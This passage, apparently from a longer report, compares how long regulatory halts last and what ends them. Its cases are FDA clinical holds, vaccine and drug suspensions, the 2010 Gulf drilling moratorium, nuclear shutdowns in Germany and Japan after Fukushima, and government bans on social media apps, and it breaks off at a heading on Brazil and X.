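The median of 111 days covers only the 64 holds that ended within the year. The median of all 125 holds is the 63rd shortest, which is the second longest of those 64. The longest of the 64 lasted 341 days, so the true median could be nearly that high, about three times 111. The FDA lifted 19 of the 25 holds on drugs for rare diseases within a year, compared with 45 of the other 100. Patients with rare diseases often have no alternative treatment, which may have made everyone involved more eager to resolve the problem, but 25 holds is a small sample.

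The FDA cited product quality in about half of the 125 cases and the clinical plan in about half, sometimes citing both. More than nine in ten of the clinical objections were about safeguards missing from the trial plan, such as rules for when to stop dosing, rather than harm seen in patients.

Samples of publicly announced holds give a different impression. *Reducing The Number Of Clinical Holds On Cell And Gene Therapies* (Kweder and Hilscher, 2024) attributes most holds on cell and gene therapies, which use living cells or alter patients' genes, to side effects or deaths. Both impressions can be right, since a company with a trial under way has patients who can be harmed. But companies also choose what to announce. A student poster from the University of Southern California noted that only publicly traded companies have to tell their shareholders about holds. The poster listed 94 holds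 from January 2020 to January 2024, according to CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024).

The FDA's drug centre imposed 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, and its centre for vaccines and other biological products imposed 115 in calendar year 2022, Pink Sheet found through a records request. If 2022 was typical, the 94 holds were only about one in twenty of the total. The Wall Street Journal counted 747 holds in 2022 through its own records request, according to the investment blog Awesome Capital (2024). The two totals may differ because they count different things, but by either count most holds never reach the news.

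The poster also gave an average length of 6.2 months, the same as for the 33 cell and gene therapy holds. The periods overlap too, so this is probably the same finding.

### Why manufacturing problems take longest

Holds over manufacturing lasted longer than holds over safety in both groups of treatments with separate figures for each. Kweder and Hilscher report that manufacturing problems with cell and gene therapies took an average of 8.4 months to resolve, compared with four to six months for side effects, missing animal data or changes to the trial plan. For cancer drugs, manufacturing holds lasted 108 days and safety holds lasted 74.

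A death is more alarming than a flaw in a batch record, but a company can often respond to a death by lowering the dose, adding a blood test, or excluding patients with a certain condition. Those changes need new documents, whereas a manufacturing problem may require the company to develop a new test of the drug's strength, or to make new batches and show that they match the old ones. The kind of work needed to resolve a hold therefore seems to predict its length better than the severity of the event that triggered it. The aircraft cases also fit this pattern.

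The regulator's workload also matters, at least for how often it imposes holds. Peter Marks, then head of the FDA's biological products centre, acknowledged that the centre had trouble getting through applications with the staff it had. Kweder, a former senior FDA official, and Hilscher argue that an overworked reviewer may impose a hold when a conversation with the company would have been enough. They are consultants to drug companies, so they have an interest in this argument, but officials seem to have accepted part of it. The agency ran a pilot programme in 2023 and 2024 to which *CBER/OTP clinical hold pilot assessment for cellular and gene therapy INDs* attributes a reduction in holds on gene therapies, as Inside Health Policy (2025) reported. Tull, Boehmer and colleagues, who wrote the study, are current and former officials assessing their own agency's work.

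Few companies challenge holds in court. Most expect to need the same reviewers' approval later, which gives them a good reason not to sue. Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, sued the FDA in November 2019 over holds on an eye treatment, arguing that the agency had imposed them without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold in January 2020, Pink Sheet reported. The lawsuit may have sped up the decision, or the FDA may have lifted the hold because the company answered its questions.

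Lifting a hold doesn't guarantee that a drug's development will continue. In three of the 33 cell and gene therapy holds, the company resumed the trial but gave up soon afterwards, and in one more it stopped the trial before the FDA had lifted the hold. By contrast, some of Bluebird Bio's gene therapies reached approval. The FDA put trials of them on hold in 2021 after several participants developed myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can become leukaemia. The agency approved two of the therapies in 2022 although the cancer risk remained, after its outside advisers had judged that the benefits outweighed it.

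### Halting products already in use

The same choice arises with approved medicines and vaccines, on a much larger scale.

| Product | Halt began | Lifted | Length | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tysabri | 28 February 2005 | 5 June 2006 | 462 days | Sale to registered patients only |
| AstraZeneca vaccine, Germany | 15 March 2021 | 19 March 2021 | 4 days | General use, limited to older people from the end of March |
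| AstraZeneca vaccine, Denmark | 11 March 2021 | Never | Permanent after 34 days | Nothing |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | 13 April 2021 | 23 April 2021 | 10 days | Same vaccine with a warning |
| Ixchiq, people aged 60 and over | 9 May 2025 | 6 August 2025 | 89 days | Use by adults at high risk of infection |
| Elevidys | 18 July 2025 | 28 July 2025 | 10 days | Use in patients who can walk |
| Ixchiq, all ages | 22 August 2025 | Never | Abandoned by the firm | Nothing |

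Of the American halts, only the second halt of Ixchiq was a formal order against a product on the market. In the others, the FDA made a recommendation or a request, or the companies stopped sales themselves. These cases are useful here, though a strict count of suspensions would exclude them, because their start and end dates are public, unlike those of most requests, and they show how a regulator decides that a product may return.

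### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that vaccinators stop using the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain and had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. One had died. By then, vaccinators had given more than 6.8 million doses.

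The recommendation had no legal force, but federal vaccination sites stopped at once and the states followed. Officials said they expected the pause to last days. They set no numerical threshold for ending it, but they named a purpose that was easy to fulfil, which was to tell doctors, before they saw the next patient, that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, can make this condition worse.

The CDC's outside advisers met on 14 April but postponed a vote because they had too little data. By their next meeting on 23 April, the agencies had found 15 cases among almost 8 million doses. All the patients were women, 13 of them under 50, and three had died. The known rate had doubled in ten days, but the advisers voted to resume vaccination.

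A comparison of the clotting risk with the harm from COVID-19 persuaded them. The CDC expected about seven cases of clotting for every million women aged 18 to 49 who got the vaccine. It estimated that the same million doses would prevent 297 hospital admissions, 56 of them to intensive care, and six deaths from COVID-19. If one in five clotting patients died, as in the first 15 cases, seven cases would mean one or two deaths. For women aged 50 and over, the CDC expected one case of clotting and 394 deaths prevented per million doses.

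The weak point of the CDC's analysis was that it compared the Johnson & Johnson vaccine with no vaccine, although most Americans could by then get the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines, which did not have this side effect. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine's advantage was that it took a single dose, which mattered for people whom vaccinators might not reach twice. Ten advisers voted to resume its use for all adults, four voted against and one abstained. Some of the opponents wanted a stronger warning for younger women.

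The FDA and CDC lifted the pause the same day and added a warning about the vaccine's risk to women under 50. Over the next two years the agencies moved towards the dissenters' position. In December 2021 the CDC advised people to choose the other vaccines. In May 2022, after 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, the FDA limited the vaccine mostly to adults who could not or would not take another one. It withdrew the authorisation in June 2023 at the company's request. Because good substitutes were available, officials could restrict the vaccine gradually without reimposing the halt.

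### AstraZeneca's vaccine in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses vaccines for the European Union, but each government runs its own vaccination programme and can stop using a vaccine that the EMA still considers safe. In March 2021 more than a dozen did so. Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine on 11 March, at first for 14 days, after reports of blood clots, including a death. Norway and Iceland also suspended it that day. Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed on 15 March.

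On 18 March the EMA concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, though it could not rule out a link with rare clots accompanied by low platelets. It had reviewed 25 such cases among about 20 million people vaccinated in Britain and the European Economic Area. Germany, France and Italy resumed vaccination the next day, and Spain did so on 24 March.

Denmark suspended the AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine for 14 days in March 2021, extended the suspension by three weeks, and dropped the vaccine from its national programme on 14 April. Norway dropped it in May.

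Timing explains part of the difference. On 7 April the EMA confirmed that the clots were a very rare side effect, so Denmark had firmer evidence of harm when it decided than Germany had on 19 March. But the countries that had resumed did not stop again when the evidence of harm grew stronger. Most restricted the vaccine by age. France had already limited it to people aged 55 and over when it resumed, and Germany limited it to those aged 60 and over at the end of March.

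The Danish health authority did not dispute the EMA's overall verdict. It estimated the risk at about one case in 40,000 people vaccinated and weighed this against the vaccine's benefit in Denmark in April. The epidemic there was under control, most elderly Danes had already had a vaccine, and other vaccines were on the way. Going without AstraZeneca's vaccine would delay the programme by some weeks. Søren Brostrøm, the authority's director, said he would have used the vaccine if Denmark had been in a severe outbreak.

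The Danish decision is easier to defend than it looked at the time, because the danger of the vaccine was much the same everywhere but the danger of going without it depended on the local epidemic and on supplies. A regulator who asks only whether a product is safe will miss this, and anyone comparing the lengths of suspensions across countries may mistake a difference in need for a difference in caution.

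### What the pauses did to public confidence

Confidence in the halted vaccines fell. In March 2021 the polling company YouGov found that 61% of people in France, 55% in Germany and 52% in Spain considered the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe, all well above the shares a month earlier. Most of the interviews took place before the EMA's verdict, so the poll can't show whether the verdict helped. In Britain, which had not suspended the vaccine, 77% still thought it safe. People there had read much of the same news about clots, which suggests that the suspensions caused some of the loss of confidence elsewhere. But the vaccine was developed at Oxford, and British attitudes to it had been warmer from the start.

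The health policy organisation KFF polled people in the United States during and just after the pause in use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Of those polled, 46% were confident that the vaccine was safe, compared with 69% for each of the two main alternatives. About one in five unvaccinated adults said the news had changed their minds in some way about getting vaccinated. Even so, the share of all adults who had been vaccinated or wanted a vaccine as soon as possible rose slightly that month.

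Daily vaccinations in the United States peaked in mid-April, at about 3.4 million, and then fell for months. The people keenest to be vaccinated had mostly been vaccinated by then, so a decline would have come even without the pause, which critics blamed for it. In Europe, the YouGov polls found no comparable loss of confidence in the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Denmark, which went further than almost any other country in rejecting a vaccine, had fully vaccinated about three-quarters of its population by the autumn, one of the highest shares in Europe. A pause seems to hurt the paused product much more than vaccination in general, at least where people can get another vaccine.

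Regulators would most like to compare the pause with what would have happened if officials had carried on and people had learned about the clots later, but nobody can observe that.

### Tysabri and return under restricted use

Biogen Idec and Elan withdrew Tysabri, their multiple sclerosis drug, from the American market on 28 February 2005, after about three months on sale. Two patients in a trial had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or severely disables. The companies later found a third case, and two of the three patients died. The companies had stopped sales themselves, but the FDA put the drug's trials on hold, so they needed the agency's consent to give Tysabri even to trial patients.

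PML comes from a common virus that the immune system normally keeps in check. Tysabri works by keeping immune cells out of the brain, which is probably also why it lets the virus do harm there. The drug could not be changed to separate the two effects, but the companies could measure the danger. Researchers tracked down more than 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials, examined them for signs of PML, and found no further cases. They estimated the risk at about one in 1,000 over roughly 18 months of treatment, with an upper bound of nearly three in 1,000.

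In February 2006 the FDA let a trial of Tysabri resume. In March its outside advisers heard from patients, some of whom said they would gladly accept the risk, and voted unanimously to bring the drug back. Tysabri had cut relapses by about two-thirds in trials, more than existing treatments had in their own trials. The FDA allowed sales to resume on 5 June 2006.

The FDA attached new conditions to Tysabri's return to the market. Every patient, prescriber, pharmacy and infusion centre had to enrol in a programme called TOUCH. A nurse had to ask the patient about new symptoms before each monthly infusion, and doctors had to report on each patient at regular intervals. Patients were generally to take Tysabri alone, because the two multiple sclerosis patients who had developed a rare brain infection were also taking another drug that acts on the immune system.

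The conditions did not prevent PML. By early 2012 doctors had confirmed 212 cases among almost 100,000 patients, about 2.1 in 1,000, which was twice the researchers' central estimate but within the range they had given. By tracking patients, the companies learned that the risk was highest for those who carried antibodies to the virus, had taken immune-suppressing drugs before, or had used Tysabri for more than two years. Doctors could then test patients for the antibodies and steer those at high risk to other drugs. Restricted use produced this evidence, which keeping the drug off the market could not have done, but some patients died as a result.

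Restrictions on a returning drug work only if someone controls each use. Tysabri is given as a monthly infusion at a clinic, so the programme could check every patient at each visit. The same rules would be much harder to enforce for a tablet that people take at home.

### Elevidys and Ixchiq

In the summer of 2025, the FDA's centre for biological products halted two treatments that could kill some recipients, and it permanently lifted the halt on only one.

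Elevidys is a gene therapy made by Sarepta Therapeutics for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. The FDA first put a trial of it on hold in 2018, for two months. Sarepta reported the death of a teenage patient from liver failure in March 2025 and a second in June. Both patients had lost the ability to walk, and in June the company stopped supplying the drug to such patients. In July it emerged that a 51-year-old man had died in a trial of a different Sarepta therapy that uses the same virus to carry genes into cells.

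On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, and it put the company's trials of related therapies on hold. Sarepta at first refused to stop supplying boys who could still walk, saying it had seen no new danger to them. It gave in on 21 July and stopped shipments at the end of the next day. The FDA was then investigating the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil who had taken the drug and could walk. On 28 July it said that the death was unrelated to the drug and that shipments could resume for patients who could walk. The halt lasted six days, or ten counting from the FDA's request. In November the FDA permanently restricted the drug to patients who can walk and added its most serious type of warning, about liver injury.

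Ixchiq, a vaccine made by the French company Valneva, uses a live, weakened form of the chikungunya virus to protect against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and joint pain. On 9 May 2025 the FDA and CDC recommended pausing its use in people aged 60 and over while the agencies investigated 17 serious reactions, two of them fatal. The FDA ended that pause on 6 August and narrowed the vaccine's use to people at high risk of exposure. On 22 August it suspended Valneva's licence with immediate effect, citing four new reports of serious illness resembling chikungunya. By then it knew of more than 20 such cases. One patient, whose spinal fluid contained the vaccine's strain of the virus, had died of brain inflammation. Valneva withdrew its American licence application in January 2026, so Ixchiq counts among the products that firms abandoned during a suspension.

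Ixchiq's danger was better understood than Elevidys's. The live vaccine had given some people a version of the disease it was meant to prevent. Understanding the cause did not help, because Valneva could not remove the live virus from the vaccine. Elevidys did not need to be changed, because the deaths had occurred in an identifiable group. Once the Brazilian case had been set aside, the FDA could exclude that group and let everyone else continue.

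The FDA could have tried the same approach with Ixchiq by advising older people not to get it, as it had from May until early August. It decided instead that the benefits did not outweigh the risks in most plausible situations. Few Americans are ever exposed to chikungunya. The FDA had approved the vaccine based on antibody levels, and Valneva had not yet confirmed that it prevented disease. A second chikungunya vaccine, which contains no live virus, had been on sale since earlier that year. Boys with Duchenne had no comparable substitute for Elevidys, although a large trial had missed its main goal and the treatment's benefit was also in dispute.

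They also had organised advocates who pressed the agency hard, as did conservative commentators and politicians who saw the halt as an attack on patients' right to try a treatment. Vinay Prasad, the head of the FDA centre responsible for both products, left his post the day after the agency let Elevidys return, and came back less than two weeks later. The FDA ended the Ixchiq pause while he was away and suspended the licence after his return. The four new reports may be enough to explain the suspension, but given the dates, it may also have depended partly on who was in charge.

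European regulators had much the same reports but left Ixchiq on the market. In May the EMA told doctors not to give it to people aged 65 and over. It lifted that restriction in July and advised that people of any age should get the vaccine only if they faced a significant risk of infection. Some European territories, above all the French island of Réunion, had recently had large outbreaks, so the vaccine offered more benefit there than in the United States, much as AstraZeneca's had offered more in Germany than in Denmark.

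## Offshore drilling after 2010 and nuclear reactors after Fukushima

Most of the aircraft and medicines that returned to use did so within weeks of the regulator's decision, because the maker was ready and customers were waiting. Energy projects can take far longer. After the US government lifted its 2010 halt on deepwater drilling, companies waited longer for the first new permit than the halt had lasted. In Japan, one reactor passed the main part of its safety review in 2017 but did not return to commercial service until 2026.

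### The drilling halt and the lawsuit

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded. Eleven workers died, and oil poured into the Gulf until engineers contained the well on 15 July. President Barack Obama gave Interior Secretary Ken Salazar 30 days to recommend new precautions, and Salazar then suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, while wells already producing oil kept running. The order took effect on 30 May and stopped work on 33 rigs, according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, a passage by the presidential commission on the spill that the drilling trade association IADC republished.

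The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which governs drilling in federal waters, lets the Interior Department suspend work that threatens serious, irreparable or immediate harm to life, property or the environment. The department's regulations also let it suspend work so that operators can install safety equipment. Officials can use either ground without finding a fault in a particular rig.

Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose vessels supply the rigs, sued on 7 June, and other service companies joined. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman of the federal district court in New Orleans blocked the order with a preliminary injunction, in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010). He thought the department had probably acted arbitrarily, because it had not explained how what it knew about one blowout justified halting every new deepwater well.

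He objected that the department's report discussed the dangers of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the order applied from 500 feet without explaining why. He also objected that officials had not analysed the danger from the 33 rigs, most of which had passed an inspection after the explosion, and had apparently not considered suspending rigs individually until each met the new rules. The report's summary also implied that outside experts had endorsed the moratorium, but officials had added the blanket version after the experts' final review. Eight of the experts said publicly that they disagreed with it.

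Feldman asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" David Guest, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, said that if a 747 crashed, the government could reasonably ground the fleet until it knew the cause. The aircraft cases partly support both arguments. The FAA grounds one model and leaves other airliners flying, because aircraft of the same model share a design. The 33 rigs did not share a design, but they all depended on blowout preventers, stacks of valves and blades meant to seal a runaway well. In one study before the court, the blades on three of six rigs had failed to cut through the test pipe. A halt based on that shared equipment would have been easier to defend than one based on water depth.

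The injunction kept Salazar's first order out of force for 20 days, but operators showed little sign of resuming drilling. For that reason, the Fifth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, refused on 8 July to suspend the injunction. On 12 July Salazar rescinded the first order and issued a second, which defined the wells it covered by their type of blowout preventer. The second order kept the original end date of 30 November, but the department could lift the halt earlier once it had dealt with drilling safety, the containment of runaway wells, and the shortage of spill-response equipment, all of which was in use on BP's spill.

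On 29 September the Fifth Circuit dismissed the government's appeal, *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), as moot because the order Feldman had blocked no longer existed. It never decided whether that order had been lawful. Judge James Dennis dissented, calling the second order "almost identical to the first", and thought the court was shirking its duty. A government that loses because it gave poor reasons can usually issue a new order with better ones. Here the lawsuit seems to have produced a better-reasoned order, but it did not put the rigs back to work.

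### Lifted in October, first permit in February

Salazar lifted the second order on 12 October, 49 days before it would have lapsed and 135 days after the first took effect. Under the Interior Department's (2010) conditions, each operator's chief executive had to certify that the company complied with every regulation, including rules less than two weeks old on well casing, cementing and blowout preventers. The operator also had to show that it could quickly get equipment to contain a deepwater blowout. The department planned to inspect each drilling operation as well.

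In October the department was still setting up a way for companies to secure that equipment, and it issued guidance on the condition only after lifting the order. According to BSEE, the bureau that now regulates offshore safety, no applicant met the condition until mid-February 2011. On 28 February BSEE's predecessor, BOEMRE, approved the first deepwater permit, which let Noble Energy finish a well it had begun four days before the explosion (BOEMRE 2011). Noble had arranged to use a capping stack, a heavy assembly of valves that crews lower onto a blown-out well to shut it. The company expected to resume drilling in late March (Noble Energy 2011). By 25 March BOEMRE had approved six deepwater permits, the sixth for a new well.

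The first permit came 139 days after the government formally lifted the moratorium and 274 days after the halt began. Some companies called the new rules a "de facto moratorium". In *Feds Lift Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), Peter Lehner, executive director of the environmental group NRDC, called the lifting premature because nobody yet knew what had caused the blowout.

Salazar relied on containment, as the FAA did with the 787's batteries. Boeing had built and tested its steel box before the FAA let the 787 fly, so the plane's owners did their waiting during the grounding. But Salazar lifted the halt before any operator had shown that it could contain a blowout, so drillers had to wait after the halt ended. An authority can officially end a suspension earlier without getting anyone back to work sooner.

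Drillers went to court over this second wait too. Before the spill the government had decided permits in about two weeks, but by February 2011 five applications involving the drilling contractor Ensco had been pending for four to nine months, Courthouse News reported. Feldman had refused to intervene in January, but in February he gave the department 30 days to approve or reject them, because "not acting at all is not a lawful option". Noble received a permit for a well that used an Ensco rig later that month, but the first proof of containment capability also came that month, so the effect of the ruling is hard to isolate. In May he ordered decisions on six more applications and called the permits granted so far "a scant few", according to Fox News.

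The standing US rule on offshore suspensions, reproduced in FindLaw's *How long does a suspension last?*, allows up to five years for each suspension and lets the regulator impose them consecutively, with no maximum for the series. A suspension that the regulator orders normally ends as its letter specifies, but the regulator can end it sooner if the circumstances that justified it no longer exist. The end of a suspension does not remove an operator's need for a permit.

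### What the drilling halt cost

| Estimate of losses from a six-month halt | Jobs | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Interior Department, preliminary | 23,000 | Not given here |
| Joseph Mason, July 2010 | 8,000 | $2.1 billion in economic activity |
| Federal inter-agency report, 16 September 2010 | 8,000–12,000 | $1.8 billion in drilling spending |
| Joseph Mason, September 2010 | 19,536 | $5 billion in economic activity |

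Mason, a finance professor at Louisiana State University, published the first of the two estimates in *The Economic Cost of a Moratorium* (2010). The American Energy Alliance, an advocacy group that favours drilling, commissioned it, according to The Hayride's *Author estimates economic after-effects could be worse*. The estimate was at the bottom of the range the government published two months later. Mason's second estimate was more than twice his first and 63 to 144 percent higher than the government's. Van Ryan (2010), in *New Study*, a post for the American Petroleum Institute, described it as 40 to 60 percent higher, but that is roughly how far the government's range was below Mason's figure.

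The main disagreement was over whether companies would lay off their crews. Earlier studies had assumed they would lay off everyone. *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010) drew on reports from rig operators, who said they had kept most of their workers, and estimated that average rig employment had fallen by about 2,000. Its total also included the resulting losses to suppliers and shops. Employment in the five Louisiana parishes that depended most on drilling had risen by 0.7% between April and July. In Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, only 820 of more than 300,000 people claiming unemployment insurance blamed the moratorium.

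These figures probably understate the harm, because self-employed people could not claim unemployment insurance and the spill clean-up was creating jobs in the same places. The administration was also judging its own policy, and Louisiana politicians asked why it had not done the analysis before the halt. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the Interior Department's early estimate of 23,000 lost jobs.

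The officials also estimated that the halt would cut Gulf oil output by about 31,000 barrels a day in late 2010 and 82,000 a day in 2011. They regarded this oil as delayed, not lost, and expected no noticeable effect on the world price.

All these estimates assumed a six-month halt, but drillers waited nine months for the first permit, so the true losses could have been larger. They could also have been smaller, because the officials assumed that without the moratorium, drilling would have continued as normal, which they admitted was unlikely after such a spill.

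### Germany's three-month moratorium

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami off Japan led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Within days the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, announced a three-month moratorium. State authorities ordered the seven oldest reactors shut down, using a power in the Atomic Energy Act meant for dangerous plants. An eighth was already out of service, and none of the eight restarted.

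The moratorium was supposed to give officials time for a safety review. In May the government's Reactor Safety Commission reported that German plants were fairly robust, but a separate ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. Parliament followed the ethics commission and passed a law, effective in August 2011, that ended the eight reactors' right to operate and set closing dates for the other nine. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

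In 2013 German courts ruled that the order against RWE's Biblis plant had been unlawful, partly because the state had not given the company a proper hearing. By then the new law had ended the plant's right to operate, so the ruling could bring RWE money but could not let it restart the plant. The airlines that challenged the DC-10 ban had also won too late for the ruling to matter.

### How Japan's reactors stopped and restarted

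Japan's 54 reactors shut down at different times rather than under a single order. Some stopped during the earthquake, and the rest stopped for regular inspections and could not get permission to restart. All were off by May 2012. They stayed off for more than three years, except for two at Ohi that ran under provisional rules from July 2012 to September 2013. The length of the suspension therefore has to be measured separately for each reactor.

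Japan first needed a new regulator because the old one belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2012 the government replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). Utilities had no permanent standards to meet until the NRA issued them in July 2013, more than two years after the accident. Several utilities applied to restart reactors that month, and Sendai 1 became the first to restart under the new rules in August 2015. Compliance has cost between $700 million and $1 billion per reactor, regardless of size, according to *Nuclear Power in Japan*, a survey by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body.

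A utility also needs local consent to restart a reactor. This requirement rests mostly on custom and on agreements between the utility and its neighbours, but no utility has been willing to restart without consent. TEPCO, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, needed several such approvals for its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the world's largest by capacity.

| Date | Step toward restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 |
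|---|---|
| March 2012 | TEPCO takes the reactor offline for inspection |
| September 2013 | TEPCO applies to restart it |
| December 2017 | NRA approves the basic design |
| October 2020 | NRA approves the detailed design and safety programme |
| 2021 | NRA bars TEPCO from operating the plant over lapses in anti-terrorism security |
| December 2023 | NRA lifts the ban |
| November 2025 | Governor of Niigata Prefecture gives his approval |
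| December 2025 | Prefectural assembly clears the way |
| January 2026 | TEPCO restarts the reactor |
| April 2026 | Reactor returns to commercial operation |

The reactor was off for 13 years and 10 months, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026). If the end of the operating ban counts as the formal lifting, the reactor took another two years to restart. Local politicians could also ask for concessions. In 2017 the mayor of Kashiwazaki wanted a plan to decommission at least one of the plant's five other reactors. Before the final votes, TEPCO promised ¥100 billion and the national government offered to pay for evacuation routes. TEPCO has postponed restarting unit 7 until 2029 or 2030, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA, 2026). In November, Paraskova (2026) reported in *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays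 Reactor Restart* that a construction problem had further delayed the plant's second restart.

Residents opposed to a restart could also go to court. In March 2016 judges in Otsu, in the prefecture next to the Takahama plant, barred the plant from operating two of its reactors, one of which was running at the time. A higher court overturned the order a year later. The Hiroshima High Court stopped Ikata 3 in 2017 and again in 2020, and both orders were later lifted. These lawsuits kept the reactors offline for months or years, but all three have since returned to service.

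The NRA could stop a reactor again after approving it. In 2019 it refused to extend the deadlines for building backup control facilities for use in a terrorist attack, and several operating reactors had to shut down until their owners finished the work. Mihama 3, which had restarted in June 2021, was shut down again by October.

Fifteen of Japan's 33 operable reactors had restarted by July 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Japan*. Utilities have given up on the other 21 of the original 54. Ten of the 18 operable reactors still waiting had applied to restart, but Chubu Electric withdrew two of those applications in September. An independent committee had found that Chubu's staff felt pressure from senior managers to manipulate earthquake data for the Hamaoka plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Chubu could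 legally have refused the request from the prime minister, Naoto Kan, to shut Hamaoka in May 2011, but it complied, and the plant has been closed since.

Restarts have also slowed. Nine of the 15 reactors restarted between August 2015 and June 2018, and only six in the eight years since. One explanation is that the easier cases went first. The first nine were all pressurised-water reactors, a different type from Fukushima's. Boiling-water reactors like Fukushima's needed extra venting equipment, which also required prefectural approval, and the first did not restart until 2024. But waiting probably also made some restarts less likely, because the upgrades cost about as much for a small old reactor as for a large new one, and an old one had fewer years left to earn the money back. A law in force since June 2025 partly solves this problem by excluding time offline from a reactor's 60-year operating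 limit.

### Why the two countries ended up so far apart

Germany and Japan were responding to the same accident, and the reactors they suspended were mostly undamaged. Japan had more to lose by giving them up. It got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power before the accident, against a little over a fifth in Germany, and it imports about 90% of its energy. Its annual bill for liquefied natural gas rose from about $20 billion in 2010 to $70 billion in 2013, partly because prices rose. Germany had coal, growing wind and solar power, and power lines to its neighbours. Japan has no power lines to other countries, and little power can pass between its eastern and western halves because their grids run at different frequencies.

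Dependence on nuclear power cannot fully explain the difference between Germany and Japan, since Japan managed for nearly two years with no reactors running. A 2002 law had already set a phase-out in Germany, and Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only in late 2010, so in 2011 she was largely abandoning a recent and unpopular change. Japan had been planning to raise nuclear power's share of electricity to about half. Its government tried to reverse course after the accident but lost the 2012 election, and the next government backed restarts.

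That support did not get the reactors running quickly. In 2022 Japan's prime minister promised to speed up the restart of nine reactors by that winter and seven more by the following summer, but missed both targets. The regulator, governors, local assemblies and courts could each hold up a restart, and the national government could not overrule most of them. In Germany, parliament needed to pass only one law to make the halt permanent.

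These bodies could delay Japan's return to nuclear power, but only the national government could end it nationwide. Instead, in 2025 the government dropped its commitment to reduce dependence on nuclear power as much as possible, and in July 2026 it set a target of replacing two to five old reactors by the 2040s.

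## Bans on social media apps

A government that bans a social media app usually wants the company to delete posts, name a local representative, pay a fine or change owners. The company usually has no technical fault to repair, whereas Boeing could put a steel box around a battery and TEPCO could refit a reactor. The ban tends to last until either the government or the company decides that giving in is better than holding out.

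| Ban | Order in force | Formal lifting | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter in Nigeria | 5 June 2021 | 13 January 2022 | 222 days | Twitter accepted the government's conditions |
| X in Brazil | 30 August 2024 | 8 October 2024 | 39 days | X met the court's demands |
| TikTok in the United States | 19 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | 368 days, but offline for about 14 hours | Sale of the American business |
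| TikTok in India | 29 June 2020 | Never | Over six years so far | Nothing |
| 26 platforms in Nepal | 4 September 2025 | 8 September 2025 | 4 days | Deadly protests |

### Nigeria and Twitter

In June 2021 Twitter deleted a comment by Nigeria's president, Muhammadu Buhari, that many readers had taken as a threat of violence against separatists. The government announced on 4 June that it was suspending Twitter, and networks blocked the site the next day. Officials said people persistently used the platform for activities that could undermine the country, according to DW's *Nigeria lifts ban on Twitter after 7 months* (2022). When they lifted the suspension, they again blamed subversive and criminal users and did not mention the deleted comment, according to the full statement in PRNigeria's *President Buhari Lifts Suspension of Twitter Operation in Nigeria* (2022).

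The Nigerian government's official reason for banning Twitter was the spread of false news, which Twitter could never have proved had stopped. The conditions for its return were instead that it register as a business, pay tax and handle posts that Nigerian law prohibits. Buhari appointed a seven-member committee to negotiate, which set up a 20-member technical committee. The technical committee's recommendation went to a minister, who wrote a memo to Buhari, and Buhari approved Twitter's return.

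Twitter promised to set up a Nigerian company by the end of March 2022, appoint a country representative, pay the taxes it owed, help write a code of conduct, and give officials direct channels for reporting posts. The government lifted the ban on the basis of these promises, before the company existed. Global Voices' *Twitter's deal with Nigerian government sacrifices digital rights* (2022) called the deal a rolling back of freedom of expression. But Twitter may have conceded less than its critics feared, or than the government wanted Nigerians to think. By the government's own account, one of the two reporting channels dealt with posts that broke Twitter's existing rules, and the other required a legal justification for each report.

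NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet access, estimated that the 222-day Twitter ban cost Nigeria about $250,000 an hour, or $1.3 billion in total. That is about half a percent of the country's output in those months. The estimate came from a general formula based on the size of the economy, not a count of lost sales, and many Nigerians kept using Twitter through a VPN, software that hides a user's location. The number of people affected is also unclear. Nairobi News' *Nigeria lifts Twitter ban after 7 months* gives more than 40 million users, a figure many outlets repeated, but Twitter's advertising data implied about 3 million.

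Nigerian groups and journalists sued in the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc. In an interim ruling in June 2021, the court left the ban in place but told Nigeria not to punish people or media outlets for using Twitter, according to the press freedom group CPJ (2021). The attorney general had threatened to prosecute users. The court gave its final judgment on 14 July 2022, six months after the ban ended. Media Defence, which represented the plaintiffs, reports in *ECOWAS Court finds Nigeria violated freedom of expression with Twitter blocking* that the court found Nigeria had violated the plaintiffs' rights, and ordered it to adopt a legal framework that met human rights standards and not to block Twitter again. The interim ruling probably did more for Nigerians who wanted to use Twitter, because it came while the ban was in force.

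### Brazil and X

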